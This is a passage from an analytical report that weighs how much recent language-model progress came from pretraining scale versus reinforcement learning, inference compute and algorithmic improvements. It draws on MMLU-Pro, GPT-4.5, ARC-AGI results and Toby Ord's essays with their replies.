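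Together the two factors come to 44 over six years. Ho's doubling time of about eight months would give about 512 over the same period, so this experiment also suggests that small models benefit much less from modern methods than the historical trend implies.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. They think its main value was making larger runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory, which an experiment at a small fixed budget can't measure. They also think careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to store mediocre text along with the good. Their budget was about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for the smallest of the eight GPT-3 models, so the 12-to-3.7 ratio may not hold for commercial models.

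### Compute and a harder multiple-choice test

Loss and scores on easy benchmarks are weak evidence of performance on hard ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They corrected each score p for guessing and converted it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). They then estimated how the log-odds depended on training compute, release period and developer, and attributed the remainder to the individual model.

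Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. That raises a model's score from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%, so the gain in percentage points depends on the starting score.

The best model at the start of the period was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the best at the end was GPT-4.5. The gain between them breaks down as follows.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
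|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between Meta and OpenAI | +0.3 |
| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (from 30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

By this accounting, compute explains more than the whole gain. The entry for how well the two models used their compute is negative because Llama 2 scored well above what the formula predicts for a Meta model of its size and date, while GPT-4.5 scored somewhat below the prediction for an OpenAI model.

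The figure of 2.9 may be too high, for two reasons. First, OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's compute, and the figure in the data, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outside estimate. Ord's rough numbers for GPT-4 (a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens) imply about 6 × 10²⁵. Ten times that is 6 × 10²⁶, nearly seven times lower than the estimate for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would contribute about 2.3. Second, among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47. At that rate, compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5.

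Mertens and colleagues found that scale was the largest factor in progress on hard benchmarks, whether or not they included models with estimated compute, and that this also held at the frontier. But they left out reasoning models because nobody publishes how much inference compute those use. With ten of them added, progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks at the best score that any post-trained model reaches with a given amount of pretraining compute. This score rises steadily with compute, but how far base models fall below it varies by task. More pretraining therefore seems to raise the scores that post-training can achieve, though the base model itself may not improve as much.

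### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of scale alone at the frontier. It had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). It had ordinary post-training, like GPT-4o, but did not reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives these scores, which differ slightly from the Anthropic version in the last section.

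| Model | Released | Long reasoning | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o (latest 2024 version) | November 2024 | No | 129.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.4 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Yes | 141.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.4 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | 144.9 |

GPT-4.5 scored 7 points above GPT-4o and 11 above GPT-4, so the extra compute helped. But o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had come close to GPT-4.5's score five months earlier, and o3-mini had already beaten it by 4 points. GPT-4.1, which had no long reasoning, equalled it within two months. The confidence intervals are several points wide, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

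These results agree with an estimate by Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 used that tenfold increase, a more expensive approach, and scored close to the first reasoning models. Ord writes that OpenAI later quietly retired it.

The comparison may understate the benefit of scale, because OpenAI gave the smaller models reinforcement learning and long reasoning but never released a version of GPT-4.5 with both. If larger base models gain more from reinforcement learning, as Shen's larger chess models did, GPT-4.5's results show only part of the benefit of its pretraining.

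### The ARC-AGI record

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known record of progress on problems that models can't solve from memory. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links each pair and apply it to a new grid, which makes these very pure few-shot tests. People find them easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The third version uses small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that human testers could solve all of them.

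| Model | Test | Score | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | Far more pretraining, better data, post-training |
| o3 preview (December 2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | Reinforcement learning and long reasoning |
| The same, with 172 times the inference compute | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | Inference compute only |
| o3 (May 2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | A harder test |
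| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | Newer models with long reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | Much lower pretraining loss, more post-training |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% | Games instead of grids |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Much lower pretraining loss, more post-training |
| The same, keeping its reasoning between turns | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Test setup only |

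Four years of scaling, along with OpenAI's other improvements, raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by 5 points. The o3 preview then scored 70 points higher than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss. This comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on part of the public puzzle set. The released version of o3 scored 53% at its medium reasoning setting.

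Two very small systems also outscore GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has no pretraining and trains on one puzzle at a time, scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Both systems are specialized for this kind of puzzle, but their results show that low scores on ARC-AGI-1 were not simply due to a lack of pretraining.

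The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is the evidence most favourable to scale. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Later the same year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. At the time, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times as fast as before. But OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't say how much each contributed.

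The score also depended on the test setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, raised the score by 37 points to 99.9% and cut the cost from $26,000 to $19,000. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not made for the test, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

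In late 2026, the first two tests no longer separate the strongest models from cheaper ones very well, but the third still does. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three tests, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55%.

### Ord's case that inference compute did most of the work

Toby Ord argued in a series of essays in October 2025 that the gains since late 2024 came mostly from letting models think longer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had built the newer model from the older one by reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7's scores rose with the number of tokens it used. Part of its gain over the older model remains when both use the same number of tokens, and the rest comes from writing more.

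| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Reinforcement learning still matters in this account because it taught the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. But a company pays for pretraining only once, while it pays for long answers with every question.

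Ord also argued that reinforcement learning scales badly. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In Ord's reading, 100 times more inference compute raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, it needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

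Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last, which Ord estimates improved performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute would. The same gain from reinforcement learning alone would take a million (1,000²) times the compute. Companies could afford the early gains from reinforcement learning because they started with very little compute, but Ord thought that stage was nearly over.

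Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers a possible explanation based on how much information a model gets from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model is shown the correct answer for every token, which provides about 3 bits of information late in training. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether it succeeded, which provides at most 1 bit. Ord adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that knowing whether an attempt worked may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment.

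### The replies

One commenter found a gap in the link between the two arguments. If reinforcement learning yields a fixed fraction of the information that pretraining does, its curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic axis but keeps the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency falls during training. Ord accepted much of this, and the discussion produced a possible cause for such a fall. As DeepSeek's R1 trained, its attempts grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows the same way, 100 times the total compute allows only 10 times as many steps, which would halve the slope.

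Another commenter objected that inference compute can't replace training because each model reaches a plateau. In their view, GPT-4 with an enormous token budget would still do worse than GPT-5 with the same budget, so reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Later measurements support this. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, reports that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. A developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to close the gap, if it can be closed at all.

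*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested how larger inference budgets affect scores on seven hard benchmarks. Scores rose well above the published ones on research-level mathematics, the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and cybersecurity tasks, but much less on medical conversations and software engineering. At large budgets, newer models improved mainly by solving more problems and solving them more reliably, and they did not consistently use fewer tokens.

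Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but describes the data on how those gains scale as thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. In one small-scale study, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. The amount of inference needed to reach a given score also falls over time. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December.

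Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost (*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, 2026). If a model moves from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks and uses four times as many tokens, that doesn't count, because a person would also charge four times as much for the longer job. The model has become more capable at the same relative price. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was not inference scaling in this sense. The graphs in the piece use made-up data, so they don't show how much of the progress was.

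A follow-up on Redwood Research's blog addressed this with METR's data on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. Successful attempts near each model's horizon cost about 3% as much as human labor, and that ratio did not rise from one model to the next. Capping the budget at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about every three months.

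Ord had suspected the opposite, that costs were growing faster than horizons. The follow-up attributes the difference to Ord's method, which divides the largest budget a model needs for its longest successes by its typical task length. GPT-5 finished tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. The follow-up is also biased, because the tasks of a given length that a model finishes are probably the cheaper ones.

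Both sides can be right about their own evidence. On short exam questions, where the effort a person would need stays the same, most of the jump to reasoning models came with much longer answers. On software projects, longer outputs mostly reflect longer work. Both findings leave little of the progress of 2024 and 2025 to be explained by pretraining compute, which hardly figures in either analysis.

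### Progress sped up, but not everywhere

Epoch AI found that progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models on its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index. But on WeirdML, where models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, a single straight line fitted best, with no sign of a change.

WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This suggests that models improved by practicing on checkable problems, and those gains may not carry over to other work. But the evidence is weak, because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Epoch's data also cannot show which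 change caused the acceleration on the other three measures, since companies scaled up reinforcement learning and inference compute in the same few months.

### What share goes to scale

| Accounting | What it explains | Share for pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, effective compute | Growth in effective compute, 2014 to 2023 | 58% |
| Ho and colleagues, Shapley values | Lower loss between pairs of models | 60% to 95% |
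| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithmic gains, 2012 to 2023 | None directly, but 88% of the gains grow with scale |
| Patel and Han | Scores at a fixed, small budget | None by design |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 | More than 100%, or about 70% with the slope for larger models |
| Ivanov | ECI of open-weight reasoning models | At most 48% |
| Ord | Three tests, Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | None by assumption |

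These figures are shares of different quantities. Ho's 58% is a share of a logarithm of compute, Mertens' figure is a share of log-odds on one test, and Ivanov's is a share of yearly ECI points. They also cover different periods. Scale's share looks largest in studies that end before reasoning models and smallest in those that start with them, as one would expect if companies moved their spending away from scale.

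A deeper problem is that some gains require two changes together, so the share credited to each depends on the order in which they are counted. In Ord's figures for the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning added 6 points at equal reasoning length, and longer reasoning then added 28, or 82% of the total. Suppose the older model would have gained nothing from longer reasoning without reinforcement learning. Counting longer reasoning first would then give it no points and reinforcement learning all 34. A Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives longer reasoning 14 points, or 41% of the total.

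Gains from pretraining compute overlap in the same way with gains from every other source. The Transformer improved results far more with a lot of compute than with a little, and Shen's chess models improved faster under reinforcement learning when they had been pretrained on more text. Measuring how much each ingredient contributed to a leading model would require retraining it several times at full scale, leaving out one ingredient each time, and no company has published such a set of runs.
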